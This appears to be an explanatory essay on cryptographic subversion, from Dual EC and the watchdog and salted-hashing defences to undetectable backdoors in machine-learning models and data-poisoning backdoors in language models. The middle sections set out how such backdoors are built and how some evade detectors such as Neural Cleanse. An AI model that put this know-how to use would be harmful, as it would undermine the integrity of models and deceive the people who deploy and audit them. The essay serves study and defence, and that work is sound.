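Without randomness, encrypting the same message twice normally produces the same ciphertext, so an eavesdropper can spot the repetition. The sender and receiver can avoid this by each keeping a counter and using it in the encryption. Bellare and colleagues found an efficient way to convert common schemes such as GCM to this form. The two counters have to match, so the method works best over a reliable connection.

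The researchers call the underlying problem "the danger of choice". Standards committees often leave options open to satisfy vendors or settle political disputes, and each option gives a tampered program another place to hide data.

Their guarantee covers only the content of the encrypted messages. A program could still leak the key by slightly delaying some messages, or through random numbers elsewhere in the protocol, such as those that exposed Dual EC in TLS. The proof also assumes that the user's key came from an honest source.

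Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015) argued in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance* that the 2014 results depend on the requirement that every message decrypts, which seems harmless but severely limits what the attacker can do. Without this requirement, a tampered program could work correctly until it receives one secret 128-bit input, then send the user's key in place of the message. The receiver would see a single failed decryption, which looks like a network fault.

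Later attacks targeted more than the sender's program. In *Subverting Decryption in AEAD*, Armour and Poettering replaced the receiver's decryption program to attack schemes previously considered resistant. Colombo and Vizár (2025) proved that no symmetric scheme can by itself withstand an attacker who both replaces the program and steals keys.

### What a watchdog can check

Bellare and colleagues assumed honest key generation, but Young and Yung's original attacks targeted key generation. Tang, Russell and colleagues, including Yung, made the harsher assumption that the attacker supplies every algorithm the user runs. In their model, presented in the *Cliptography* lecture slides, a tester called a watchdog compares the supplied programs with a trusted specification. A design is subversion-resistant if there is a watchdog against which every efficient attacker either runs a real risk of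 being caught or gains no useful advantage.

An offline watchdog tests a product once, before anyone uses it. An online watchdog also reads the public messages that the product sends in use. An omniscient watchdog also sees the users' secrets. Only an omniscient watchdog can check that every encrypted message decrypts correctly, because the check requires the decryption key.

An offline watchdog works well on a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. The watchdog draws inputs from the distribution the program will meet in use and compares the outputs with the specification. If the program is wrong on one input in a hundred, 500 tests will catch it more than 99 per cent of the time. But if it is wrong only on one secret 128-bit input, a billion billion random tests have about 3 chances in 10^21 of hitting that input. An online watchdog can catch such a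 program once someone has triggered it, if the input and the wrong output appear in the public messages.

The watchdog can test a program that is supposed to produce random values by running it repeatedly and looking for repeats. A generator that secretly picks from a list of a million values will probably repeat one within about 1,200 runs. This test shows that the outputs are hard to guess in advance, but not that they contain no hidden messages. Young and Yung's backdoored RSA keys would pass, because the device makes a new key each time.

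The watchdog also needs a reference that the attacker can't change. Juniper's firewalls had a self-test for Dual EC, but the intruder who replaced Q also replaced the expected answer.

### Hashing the supplier's choices

Because testing misses hidden messages in random values, Tang and colleagues changed the specification so that such messages would be useless. They began with families of one-way functions, in which a public number called an index selects the function. A dishonest supplier can choose an index for which he has a secret way to reverse the function.

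Their defence is to hash the supplier's index and use the result as the real index. The supplier's secret can only work for a tiny fraction of all indices. If it worked for many, the original design would already be insecure, because an honest user who picked an index at random would often pick a vulnerable one. The hash of the supplier's index is unpredictable and almost certainly falls outside that tiny fraction. The supplier can even provide the hash program, since hashing is deterministic and a watchdog can check it.

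The same method repairs Dual EC. The user hashes whatever string the supplier provides and derives Q from the hash, much as Certicom's 2005 patent application proposed.

Hashing an RSA public key would make it unusable, because the result would no longer be a product of two primes that the owner knows. For such cases the researchers split key generation into two programs. The first produces a random string, the user hashes it, and the second turns the hash into a key by fixed rules. A watchdog can test the second program against the specification, and would catch Young and Yung's RSA attack because the program would produce different primes from the ones the specification gives for the same input.

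The program that supplies the string can still try a million strings and keep one whose final public key contains 20 bits of its choosing. That may be tolerable for a key that a device makes once, but a program that draws new randomness for every message can leak a little information each time, as in the biased-ciphertext attack. Tang and colleagues report a later result that prevents this leakage in public-key encryption.

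They also warn against unnecessary random fields. Suppose a specification requires a program to output a function's index followed by random padding. A dishonest program can pick a function with a known trapdoor and replace the padding with the trapdoor, encrypted under the attacker's key. The output still looks right, but the attacker can decrypt the padding to recover the trapdoor.

*Cliptography* (Tang and Yung, 2017), a tutorial abstract, describes this approach as redesigning specifications without altering the underlying algorithms, and suggests that standards bodies could adopt it. Users would still have to trust that the hash function behaves like a random function, which at least the main proofs assume. They would also have to trust that the program in use is the one the watchdog tested, and that it keeps no hidden memory. A device that follows the specification for its first million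 operations would pass a shorter test, unless the watchdog could set the device's memory to any state it might reach. Someone trustworthy also has to connect the separate programs, because a supplier who controls the whole device can skip the hashing step.

### Which designs can hide a trapdoor

A watchdog would have approved a faithful copy of Dual EC, because the suspected backdoor was in the specification. Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues proved in *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* that backdoored generators exist if and only if there is public-key encryption whose ciphertexts look like random bits.

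Such encryption can be used to build a backdoored generator. The designer picks a secret x and publishes X = g^x. From state s, the generator outputs g^s and moves to the state X^s. As in Young and Yung's Diffie-Hellman attack, the designer raises the output to the power x and gets (g^s)^x = X^s, the next state. Each output is in effect an encryption of the next state that the designer can decrypt. Dual EC has the same structure, except that it drops some bits.

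For the other direction, suppose Alice has a backdoored generator and publishes its parameters. To send her a 1, Bob runs the generator from a random seed and sends the output. To send a 0, he sends truly random bits. Only Alice, who has the trapdoor, can tell which he sent, so this is public-key encryption for single bits. If her trapdoor sometimes gives the wrong answer, known methods can make decryption reliable.

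Cryptographers do not know how to build practical public-key encryption from ordinary ciphers and hash functions alone. A designer who uses only those would therefore struggle to hide an asymmetric backdoor in a published generator. Dodis and colleagues suggest that this may be why nobody has reported such a backdoor in practice. A generator built this way can still have an ordinary weakness, and a supplier can still tamper with the program that implements it.

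Dual EC's biased output was not a reliable sign of a trapdoor. Anyone could use the bias to distinguish a single output from random bits with an advantage of about 1 in 100, but Dodis and colleagues showed how to build backdoored generators without this bias. In one of their generators, the attacker can use a single output to compute other outputs, earlier or later, but only about a quarter of the time. Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues showed in *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators* (2016) that even stronger backdoors are possible. Regularly mixing in fresh randomness does not always help, because some designs let the attacker work backwards through several refreshes.

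### Why hashing the output can fail

Hashing a suspect generator's output before using it hides the raw numbers an attacker needs. This would have stopped the standard attack on Dual EC, but a designer who knows which hash function users will apply can build a backdoor that works despite the hashing.

The designer's generator encrypts its state under his public key, then leaks the ciphertext one bit at a time. For each bit, it produces candidate outputs until it finds one whose hash starts with that bit. Users see normal hashes, while the designer collects the first bits, decrypts them and learns the state. This is the biased-ciphertext attack again. It works even if the hash function is perfect, and dropping most of the output doesn't stop it.

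Dodis and colleagues found that the defence works if users add a salt, a random value that the designer did not know when he finalised the generator. The generator then cannot compute the final hash in advance, so it cannot select outputs by the hash they will produce. A trillion guesses at a 128-bit salt have less than one chance in 10^26 of finding it.

Dodis and colleagues proved that salted hashing is safe even if the attacker has the trapdoor and later learns the salt, first for an ideal hash function and then under a specific assumption about real ones. Their proof uses the fact that the attacker would have to guess the raw output behind a hash to make use of it. If any raw output were likely enough to guess, the generator would repeat it so often across fresh seeds that someone without the trapdoor could notice.

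The function must also be hard to reverse. If users instead scramble each output with a reversible cipher, an attacker who learns the cipher's key can undo the scrambling and use his trapdoor.

Someone other than the designer must therefore choose the salt after the generator is final, and the generator's code must not be able to read it. These conditions are hard to guarantee in a sealed device where one supplier provides both the generator and the hashing.

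### Constants that anyone can recompute

The designer can avoid some of these problems by publishing the rule that produces the constants, so that anyone can recompute them. Cryptographers often start from familiar numbers such as π or the square root of 2, which they call nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers. These verifiably generated constants are supposed to show that the designer was not free to pick a weak value.

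*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015) shows how much freedom the designer can still have. The paper is mock advice to a saboteur called Jerry, who secretly knows an attack that works on a small fraction of elliptic curves and wants to get one of those curves into a standard.

They first tested curves made by hashing a random-looking seed, as in the NIST standard. As a stand-in for a real weakness, they searched for a coefficient that began with the hexadecimal digits BADA55EC, which happens by chance about once in four billion tries. They also required every curve to pass strict public security checks, which only about one in 30,000 random curves did in a related experiment. A cluster of 41 graphics cards found a suitable 256-bit curve within seven hours.

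Nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers were meant to stop designers from searching through seeds like this. Brainpool, a German consortium that objected to NIST's unexplained seeds, took its own from the digits of π and e. But someone still has to choose the number, the hash function, the method for turning hashes into coefficients, and the order in which to try candidates. Twenty choices with two reasonable options each give about a million procedures. Jerry can run them all, keep one that produces a weak curve, and write a justification for it.

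Bernstein and colleagues did this with a 224-bit curve. They used cos(1) because earlier standards had used sin(1) and e, replaced an outdated hash function with a newer one, and simplified Brainpool's search. Each decision is easy to defend, and the procedure looks cleaner than Brainpool's, but one of the resulting coefficients contains the hexadecimal digits BADA555.

They estimated that plausible variations on Brainpool's method let Jerry target a weakness that affects one curve in a million. A Microsoft proposal that favoured the simplest possible curves still let him target a weakness that affects one in a hundred thousand. In follow-up work, Jean-Philippe Aumasson wrote a program that generates nearly two million nothing-up-my-sleeve constants.

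Public rules also fail if nobody checks them. When the researchers ran Brainpool's 2005 procedure, it did not produce any of the consortium's standard curves below 512 bits. A later Brainpool document contained a slightly different procedure that did produce them. The researchers found no public mention of the mismatch, which suggests that few people had tried to reproduce the curves. They did not accuse Brainpool of sabotage.

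The demonstration assumes a secret weakness that affects enough curves for an attacker to find one, and nobody has shown that such a weakness exists. Some known attacks work on more than 1% of curves that haven't been screened against them, while another works on fewer than one in 2^100 of the 224-bit curves. Having a million procedures to choose from would not help an attacker find a curve with a weakness that rare.

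This is why a public rule would have protected Dual EC much better than it protects a choice of curve. A designer who hashes a phrase to get Q has no practical way to find d, even if he tries a million phrases. He would have to hit a point whose d he already knew, out of about 2^256 points.

A safer way to choose curves would be to fix every step of the procedure first and then draw a seed that nobody can predict or control. The public ceremony that Felten suggested for Dual EC could do this. Like the salt, it works because the designer has to commit before the random value exists.

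### Combining independent components

A user who cannot tell which of two generators is sound can run both and XOR their outputs. The result is unpredictable if one is sound and the other works independently of it. An attacker who knows every bit of the bad generator's output still has to guess the sound generator's bits, because each one determines whether the corresponding known bit is flipped.

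The generators must be independent. Suppose the good generator outputs 1011 and the bad one can read this before producing its own output. If the attacker wants the result 0110, the bad generator outputs 1101, and the XOR is 0110. The user therefore has to keep the components apart, or at least make both commit to their outputs before either can read the other's. Choosing two suppliers doesn't guarantee independence if both follow designs from the same source, as the three standards bodies did with Dual EC.

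The same idea works for key exchange. Two parties can run two different methods and hash both shared secrets together with the messages they exchanged, so an attacker must learn both secrets to compute the final key. This requires extra computation and communication, and both sides have to support it. Combining random number generators is simpler, because each side can do it without telling the other.

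In *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs*, Ball, Dodis and Goldin (2023) apply a function to the combined outputs of several generators, any or all of which may have a backdoor. The aim is to make all the backdoors provably useless. Dodis and colleagues had already shown that a fixed public function cannot do this for a single generator, which is why they needed the salt.

The user also has to check that the combination takes place. For years, Juniper's firewalls did not run the second generator that was supposed to process Dual EC's output. XORing or hashing two values is deterministic, so a watchdog that has access to the inputs can easily compare the result with the specification. If it has access only to the final random numbers, it may be unable to detect whether the second generator ran.

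## How far does the comparison with machine learning models hold?

A watchdog can catch a tampered random number generator only by comparing it with a specification. Nobody can write such a specification for a trained model's weights, because they depend on the data and on random numbers drawn during training. Two honest runs usually give different weights. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore compare a suspect model with the range of models that honest training could have produced. This carries the cryptographic definition over to machine learning, but it works only where someone can define that range.

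### The 2022 definition

Let Train be the honest training algorithm. It takes data and returns a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1 for each input. A backdoor consists of two more algorithms:

- **Backdoor** also takes data, but it returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret backdoor key.
- **Activate** takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′, close to x, for which h̃ gives the opposite answer.

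The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers produced by Backdoor and Train are computationally indistinguishable. The inspector's algorithm may have black-box or white-box access, and undetectability is a much stronger guarantee with white-box access. An undetectable backdoor must preserve the model's accuracy, because otherwise a simple accuracy test would expose it.

Young and Yung made exclusivity part of the definition of a SETUP. Goldwasser and colleagues treat the related property, non-replicability, as a separate requirement that an undetectable backdoor may fail. In their definition, an outsider has the model but not the key, and can obtain triggered versions of as many inputs as he likes. The backdoor is non-replicable if these examples improve his chance of making a new adversarial example at most negligibly. The definition measures only the improvement because many honestly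 trained models also have adversarial examples, which he might find without help.

### A signature check inside the model

A trainer can add a backdoor to any finished classifier by treating part of each input as a digital signature. Suppose an input consists of a main part w, one bit y, and n bits σ. The altered model checks whether σ is a valid signature on w and y. If it is, the model outputs y, and otherwise it outputs the original classifier's answer. Snoogle, the dishonest company in the loan example, holds the signing key. It can leave w unchanged, set y to "approve" and fill in the matching signature, which changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

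A simpler version without signatures shows why ordinary inputs do not activate the backdoor. The trainer divides the numbers in the input into groups and picks a secret bit for each group. The bit determines whether the group must contain an odd or an even number of non-negative entries, and the backdoor activates only if every group meets its condition. With three groups, an input chosen without knowledge of the bits has a one in eight chance of activating it. With 2,048 groups, the chance is one in 2^2048. The attacker can make any input activate the backdoor by changing the sign of at most one entry in each group, but anyone who reads the weights can find the secret bits and do the same.

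A signature check removes this weakness, because the weights then contain only the public verification key. Someone who reads the weights cannot find any input on which the altered model and the original differ unless they can forge a signature. They can see the check itself, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. An engineer who opens a SETUP device can similarly find the attacker's public key.

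Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra built this backdoor for image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025). They hide a message and its signature in the least significant bits of chosen pixels, and a separate block extracts and checks both. They also use the mechanism to prove who owns a model. The owner gives an auditor signed images that only the owner's model will misclassify in an agreed way. Because the check runs beside the network, further training does not weaken this watermark, but a thief who has the whole model could remove the check. Ngo and colleagues claim protection only against people with black-box access.

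As at Juniper, someone who can edit the model can replace the verification key with his own and lock out the backdoor's first owner.

### A secret in the training randomness

Goldwasser and colleagues' other main construction hides the backdoor even from inspectors who can read every weight. It applies to random Fourier features, a method for training simple networks with one hidden layer. The method draws m random vectors g₁ to g_m and then learns a weight for each. For an input x, the network computes

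w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m))

and answers with the sign of the total. Here g·x means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. The offsets b are also random, so training adjusts only the weights w.

A dishonest trainer picks a secret key k, then draws vectors g that look like ordinary random ones, except that g·k is always very close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or −1.5. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, plus possibly some full cycles. This reverses the sign of each cosine, and therefore of the total and the answer.

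For example, suppose k = (1, 2), g₁ = (0.3, 0.1) and g₂ = (−0.7, 0.6), so that g₁·k and g₂·k are both 0.5. The offsets are zero and both weights are 1. For the input x = (0.2, 0.5), the products g·x are 0.11 and 0.16, and the cosines of 2π times these products are 0.77 and 0.54. They add up to 1.31, so the network approves the loan. For x + k = (1.2, 2.5), the products are 0.61 and 0.66, the cosines are −0.77 and −0.54, and the network refuses the loan. A real input would be much longer, and the key would change only a small share of it.

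The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank could check every other step, and even see the random numbers he used, without finding anything wrong. Distinguishing his vectors of random numbers from honestly generated ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much quantum-resistant cryptography relies on the same problems being hard.

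The key is also the trigger, which is a drawback for the attacker. Anyone who sees an input before and after Snoogle alters it can subtract one from the other to get k, then flip the model's answer on any input.

| System | What the attacker tampers with | Who can use the backdoor | What an inspector sees | What one observed use reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SETUP | The program inside a device | The holder of the attacker's private key | Normal outputs, but the attacker's public key if she opens the device | Nothing, because the attacker works in private |
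| Dual EC | The choice of the published points | Anyone who knows d | That a trapdoor is possible, but not whether anyone knows d | Nothing, because the attacker works in private |
| Model with a signature check | The finished model | The holder of the signing key | Normal answers, but the check if she reads the weights | One triggered input, which does not help anyone make others |
| Model with random features | The random numbers used in training | The key holder, and anyone who has seen it used | Nothing unusual, even in the weights | The key |

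Inspectors of Dual EC could not tell whether anyone held the backdoor key, and using the key would not have exposed it. Neither model backdoor gives its designer both advantages. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether natural training methods allow a backdoor that does, meaning one that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

Dual EC's backdoor would also be undetectable to an inspector with unlimited computing power. She could find d, but she could not tell whether the designer knew it. In a random-features model with enough vectors, by contrast, she could search for a key k and would expect to find one only if the trainer had planted it.

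### A weakness that honest models also contain

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a situation closer to that of Dual EC. In the networks studied, the first layer uses fixed random weights to compress n whole numbers into a much smaller number, m, of values. The backdoor key is a list z of whole numbers that this layer maps to values near zero, so the network gives nearly the same output for the different inputs x and x + z.

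Suppose the layer has three inputs and one output, with the weights 0.83, −1.27 and 0.45. These add up to 0.01, so z = (1, 1, 1) is a suitable key. The layer's output is −2.96 for the input (3, 5, 2) and −2.95 for (4, 6, 3), which is the same input with z added. The later layers receive almost the same number both times, so their outputs cannot differ much.

This lets the attacker make a substantially different input pass for the original, whereas Snoogle can change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. That could let something harmful past a detector.

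Honestly generated random layers of this kind also contain such lists by chance, but nobody knows an efficient way to find a good one in a large layer. A dishonest trainer picks the list z first and then draws the weights to suit it. The weakness exists in either case, as d does in Dual EC, but it is dangerous only if someone knows it.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that no test, however long it runs, can distinguish the honest models from the backdoored ones with an advantage greater than about √(m/n), leaving aside smaller factors. If n is 10,000 times m, this bound is only 1 per cent, but it does not shrink fast enough to count as negligible in the cryptographic sense.

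They also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the key lets its holder bring the outputs for two inputs far closer together than any efficient algorithm can without the key, by a factor that grows roughly like 2^(n/m). Compressing the input more strongly therefore makes the backdoor harder to detect and increases the key holder's advantage over outsiders.

The proof covers deep networks only under three conditions. Training must leave the first layer at its random starting values, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much, and the network's inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. Bogdanov and colleagues defend each condition as reasonable in some settings, and digital images already consist of whole numbers. But the proof does not cover the many networks whose first layer changes during training.

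The same z works for every input, so observing one use reveals it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using z instead to settle disputes over who trained a model. The trainer could reveal z, and anyone could check it with two queries. He could also use a zero-knowledge proof to convince others that he knows z without revealing it.

### Building the random-features backdoor

Another weakness of the random-features backdoor is that someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key holder's. Bogdanov and colleagues credit two other researchers with pointing this out. Goldwasser and colleagues had proved that inspectors cannot detect the backdoor, but not that it gives its owner an advantage over everyone else.

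In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues wrote the attack in ordinary Python with two standard numerical libraries. One of the team gives an NSA email address. In their main test, the inputs had 64 numbers, the key changed ten of them, and the model used 1,200 random vectors. The backdoored model was right 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.4 per cent for a model without the backdoor.

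The real key flipped 87 per cent of the backdoored model's answers. A different parameter setting, which brought g·k closer to half-integers, raised this to more than 99 per cent. A random key flipped about 49 per cent. Collins and colleagues reasonably take the gap as evidence that the backdoor responds to its own key. But it also means an outsider who could query this model and try several random keys would often get the answer they wanted.

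The team ran six statistical tests on the backdoored model, three on its random vectors and three on its behaviour, and none found a significant difference from an honest model. The tests also found no difference between two honest models. This suggests that they do not produce false positives, but it is not evidence that they could have detected a real difference.

Support for undetectability therefore still comes from the 2022 proof, which describes what happens as sizes grow but does not specify how large a model has to be. Collins and colleagues tested inputs of at most 128 numbers and keys of at most 40, and they warn that these sizes may not be cryptographically meaningful. They did show that someone with ordinary programming skills can build the backdoor.

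### Pretrained models have no agreed reference

In the random features method, honest vectors are drawn from a known distribution. Most models in use, however, undergo long training that changes all or most of their weights. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of the trained weights, so nobody can prove that a backdoored model matches it.

One way round this is to change which models count as honest. In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues planted backdoors in a class of neural networks and language models using obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that makes a program unreadable without changing what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models in that proof must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them contrived. Obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use.

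Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, instead start from an ordinary pretrained image classifier and leave most of it unchanged. They alter its final layers, in which each artificial neuron has a list of weights. In some of these lists, the attacker adds a weak signal at the same few secret positions and hides it with random noise. A faint pattern added to an image then activates these positions in one layer after another, until the network chooses the attacker's class.

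To find the signal, an inspector has to notice that a few positions vary together slightly more than they should. If 22 of 512 positions are secret, she has more than 10^38 possible sets to check. Many researchers believe this detection problem, called Sparse PCA, has no efficient shortcut when the signal is weak enough. In its standard form, the honest lists come from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, while the suspect lists have a little extra variance θ along one secret direction.

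Choudhary and colleagues proved that detecting their backdoor is at least as hard as this problem. They assume that an inspector's advantage tends to zero as the layers grow, which is weaker than assuming that it is negligible. Unusually, the proof compares the backdoored model with the original classifier after the same kind of noise has been added to its weights, not with the original itself. If the original classifier's margins are wide enough, the noise does not change any of its answers.

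They defend this choice by arguing that a sound detector should accept any model that does its job and has no planted trigger. The noisy model meets that standard, so rejecting it is a mistake. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) reply that such a model is no longer one that training would naturally produce.

The objection matters to a buyer because she can tolerate rejecting a few harmless models. If honest suppliers do not add noise to their weights, she could treat unexplained noise as a warning without proving that it hides anything. The proof does not establish whether she could detect the noise. If she can get the original model from someone else, she can compare the two files.

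The experiments support a more limited claim. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, all three network designs tested assigned more than 93 per cent of triggered images to the attacker's chosen class. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. Three published detectors did poorly, with an average advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of network and dataset, where 0 is no better than guessing. This result covers only those detectors and models, and a better detector might beat it unless the proof's assumptions hold at these sizes.

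Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference but give up the proof. Any network that can tell deer from horses must represent the difference as a direction in the space of its internal activity. The attacker finds this direction using images of both classes, keeps only its largest components, and strengthens the weights along it. The attacker then computes a pattern that shifts the network's activity for a picture of a deer in the same direction.

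The experiments covered two network designs, four image collections and 16 pairs of classes. The backdoored models classified between 85 and 100 per cent of triggered images as the chosen class. Overall accuracy fell by between zero and nine percentage points. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, identified none of the 16 backdoors.

The same triggers also worked on many of the honest models. In one test, an honest network misclassified 96 per cent of the triggered images as the target class, and the backdoor raised this only to 100 per cent. That trigger was mostly an ordinary adversarial example, which does not need a tampered model. In another test, the backdoor raised the rate from zero to 89 per cent.

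Eggen and colleagues say they have not proved that their backdoor is undetectable. They conjecture that no practical test can tell their altered weights from normally trained ones, because training also produces strong directions that look like a planted signal. They cannot yet say how weak the planted signal has to be to escape detection. They also assume that the inspector cannot train clean models for comparison, and they accept that a strong inspector could estimate the secret direction, whereas the secret number d in Dual EC was much better protected.

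### When the attacker controls only the data

The attackers so far have controlled the training program or the weights. Most published backdoor attacks on language models instead use poisoned data. The attacker adds examples that teach the model to give a harmful output whenever an input meets some secret condition. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who relies on the labels of such examples cannot give himself the advantage that a key gives in cryptography. The argument runs as follows:

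1. The poisoned data is a list of inputs, each labelled according to whether it meets the secret condition.
2. If the attack succeeds, the trained model gives the harmful output on new inputs that meet the condition, and seldom on others.
3. Anyone can therefore use the model to sort new inputs by the condition, which means that training has learned it.
4. A defender who knows the training method and has as many labelled inputs can repeat the training and learn the condition too.

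An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to install a condition that is too hard to learn. A defender can reconstruct any condition installed this way with the same number of examples. Basing the condition on a secret key does not help the attacker, because the key affects the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight for its position, added the results, and took the remainder after division by 1,024. A list was a trigger if the remainder was 512 or more.

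In the easy version, one secret position had the weight 1 and all the others had 0, so a learner could try the 16 positions in turn to see which one fitted the labels. In the hard version, all the weights were random. For example, with three positions weighted 200, 701 and 55, the list (10, 3, 900) gives the remainder 355 and is not a trigger. Changing the 10 to 11 gives the remainder 555, which makes the list a trigger. Someone who does not know the weights sees no simple pattern in the examples.

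With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models were 86 to 94 per cent accurate at recognising the easy condition on new lists, with triggers and non-triggers weighted equally. The defender's models reached 85 to 93 per cent. On the hard condition, both sets of models scored between 48 and 51 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

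Kaneko also tried three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style and word patterns as triggers. The attacker's accuracy was 86, 79 and 90 per cent, and the defender's was 84, 80 and 88 per cent. Their designers had shown that the attacks could evade certain detectors, but a defender with enough labelled examples could still learn the triggers.

The hard version used only 16 numbers, so it was not a full-strength cryptographic problem. The experiment still shows that ordinary training fails on this kind of rule, which is enough to illustrate the argument, and the theorem does not depend on it.

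The theorem depends on the defender having labelled examples of triggers, and an attacker who rarely uses his backdoor may never give her any. In one experiment, Kaneko used a published tool to search backdoored models for likely triggers. Each trigger was a set of up to ten particular strings that all had to appear in the same text. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than she would have needed with correct labels. With three to eight, she typically needed about three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The theorem also concerns reconstructing the secret condition, which is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists.

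Kaneko's result does not rule out backdoors planted by an attacker who can do more than choose labels. Such an attacker can tamper with the training randomness, as in the random-features construction, or write a cryptographic check directly into the weights. The attacker can also design the training inputs around a secret key, or have the model consult an outside service that holds the key. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic model backdoor uses a method other than choosing labels.

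The comparison with kleptography fits best when the attacker is a company that trains a model or supplies its weights, which is the closest equivalent of Young and Yung's dishonest manufacturer. Someone who slips mislabelled examples into another party's training data can still do harm, but cannot plant a backdoor with a trigger that only the attacker can learn.

### Stolen secrets and altered decisions

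A kleptographic attacker can steal secrets just by listening, but an attacker using a model backdoor has to get a triggered input to the model, because the backdoor works by changing a decision. Snoogle, for example, needs a customer to submit an altered loan application while the bank is still using the backdoored model.

The altered application also stays in the bank's records. If the bank later discovers a signature check in the model, it can run the check on every old application and find those with a valid signature. In the random-features backdoor, the attacker adds the same key to every input they alter. Collins and colleagues point out that this repetition might show up in stored logs even if the model shows no sign of a backdoor. Users of Dual EC had no comparable way to find out which connections someone had read, even after they learned of the trapdoor.

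Replacing the model stops further misuse, although the bank still has to deal with the loans already approved. Replacing a leaky cryptographic device does not protect messages the attacker has already recorded.

Cryptography and machine learning also start from different expectations of security. Users of a sound cryptosystem expect that nobody can break it in practice, so any working trapdoor makes a large difference. Where models without backdoors already have adversarial examples, a backdoor matters only if it works more reliably than those examples, needs smaller changes to the input or is harder for others to exploit. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that their triggers can be much smaller than the changes natural adversarial examples typically need, but the weakness that Bogdanov and colleagues describe shows the need for a separate proof that only the planter can use the backdoor.

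Tampered random number generators can also affect AI systems after training. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tampered generator can determine which pictures an image model produces, without any change to the model's weights. However, the attack uses fixed or predictable numbers and no asymmetric backdoor.

Researchers planted all the model backdoors described here in order to study them. Their work does not show whether anyone has hidden a cryptographic backdoor in a model that people use. Inspecting a model's weights might reveal a signature check, but to find a well-made backdoor in the training randomness, investigators would probably need the trainer's records, a witness or inputs that trigger it.

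## What should users demand of a supplier whose product they cannot inspect?

NIST could have refused the NSA's two points because they came without a public derivation, even though it could not have found the trapdoor number by studying them. After the leaks of 2013, NIST rewrote its rules for dealing with algorithm suppliers. Buyers of machine learning models can adopt some of these rules, but a model's weights raise problems that a published algorithm does not.

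### What NIST changed

In July 2014 NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology told the agency to document its work openly, hire more cryptographers and develop standards through open competitions where appropriate. The committee said NIST could still ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to assess it and "reject it when warranted". It also asked NIST's senior managers to review the requirement to consult the NSA and seek changes wherever it hindered independent work.

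NIST took public comments on a new process in 2014 and 2015 and finalised it in March 2016. In NISTIR 7977, which sets out the process, NIST made several promises that address its failures over Dual EC:

- It will name another agency as the designer of any algorithm that the agency's staff designed, even if the law keeps the individuals' names secret.
- It will analyse the design of proposed algorithms, "including any constants used in the specification".
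- It will publish and answer the comments it receives on drafts, and give its reasons for every substantive change.
- It will ask for security proofs when it invites proposals, though an algorithm can be considered without one.

Under these rules, NIST would have had to name the NSA as the designer of Dual EC in the 2006 standard and analyse P and Q before publishing them. But federal law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, and technical staff from the two agencies meet every month. If NIST receives restricted information that affects a standard, it promises only to try to publish a meaningful summary. NIST calls formal procedures "necessary but insufficient".

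Competitions give outsiders a reason to look for weaknesses, which procedures cannot do. Researchers from many countries submit designs, explain their choices and attack each other's work. An entrant who refused to explain a constant would give rivals an easy objection. NIST warns that competitions take a lot of time and money, so it uses them only for some standards.

### The dispute over ML-KEM

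In 2024 NIST standardised ML-KEM, a lattice-based method for agreeing on a secret key that should resist quantum computers. A hybrid key exchange combines ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman exchange, so an eavesdropper has to break both. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski) defines three such hybrids, which the IETF has approved for its standards track. The dispute is over a second document, on using ML-KEM alone in TLS.

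Daniel J. Bernstein and Tanja Lange, who helped write the history of Dual EC, oppose publishing the draft for pure ML-KEM in TLS 1.3. As Ivezic (2026) explains in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, opponents argue that ML-KEM might have an undiscovered weakness, though they do not claim it is broken. They also argue that spies are already recording traffic. If someone broke ML-KEM in ten years, every recorded connection that had relied on it alone would become readable. This nearly happened with SIKE, another post-quantum method. Google and Cloudflare tested it in a hybrid, and researchers later broke it with an ordinary computer, but the hybrid's elliptic-curve half still protected the recorded traffic. Keeping that half adds only 32 bytes to an ML-KEM public key of 1,184 bytes at the middle security level.

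Some critics compare the document with Dual EC. On a cryptography mailing list, iang (2025) argued that the NSA could use an IETF standard to "trick various less educated players" into choosing the weaker option, and said this was more or less what happened with Dual EC, "or so the rumour goes". Lange has warned that readers will assume the IETF endorses any document it publishes.

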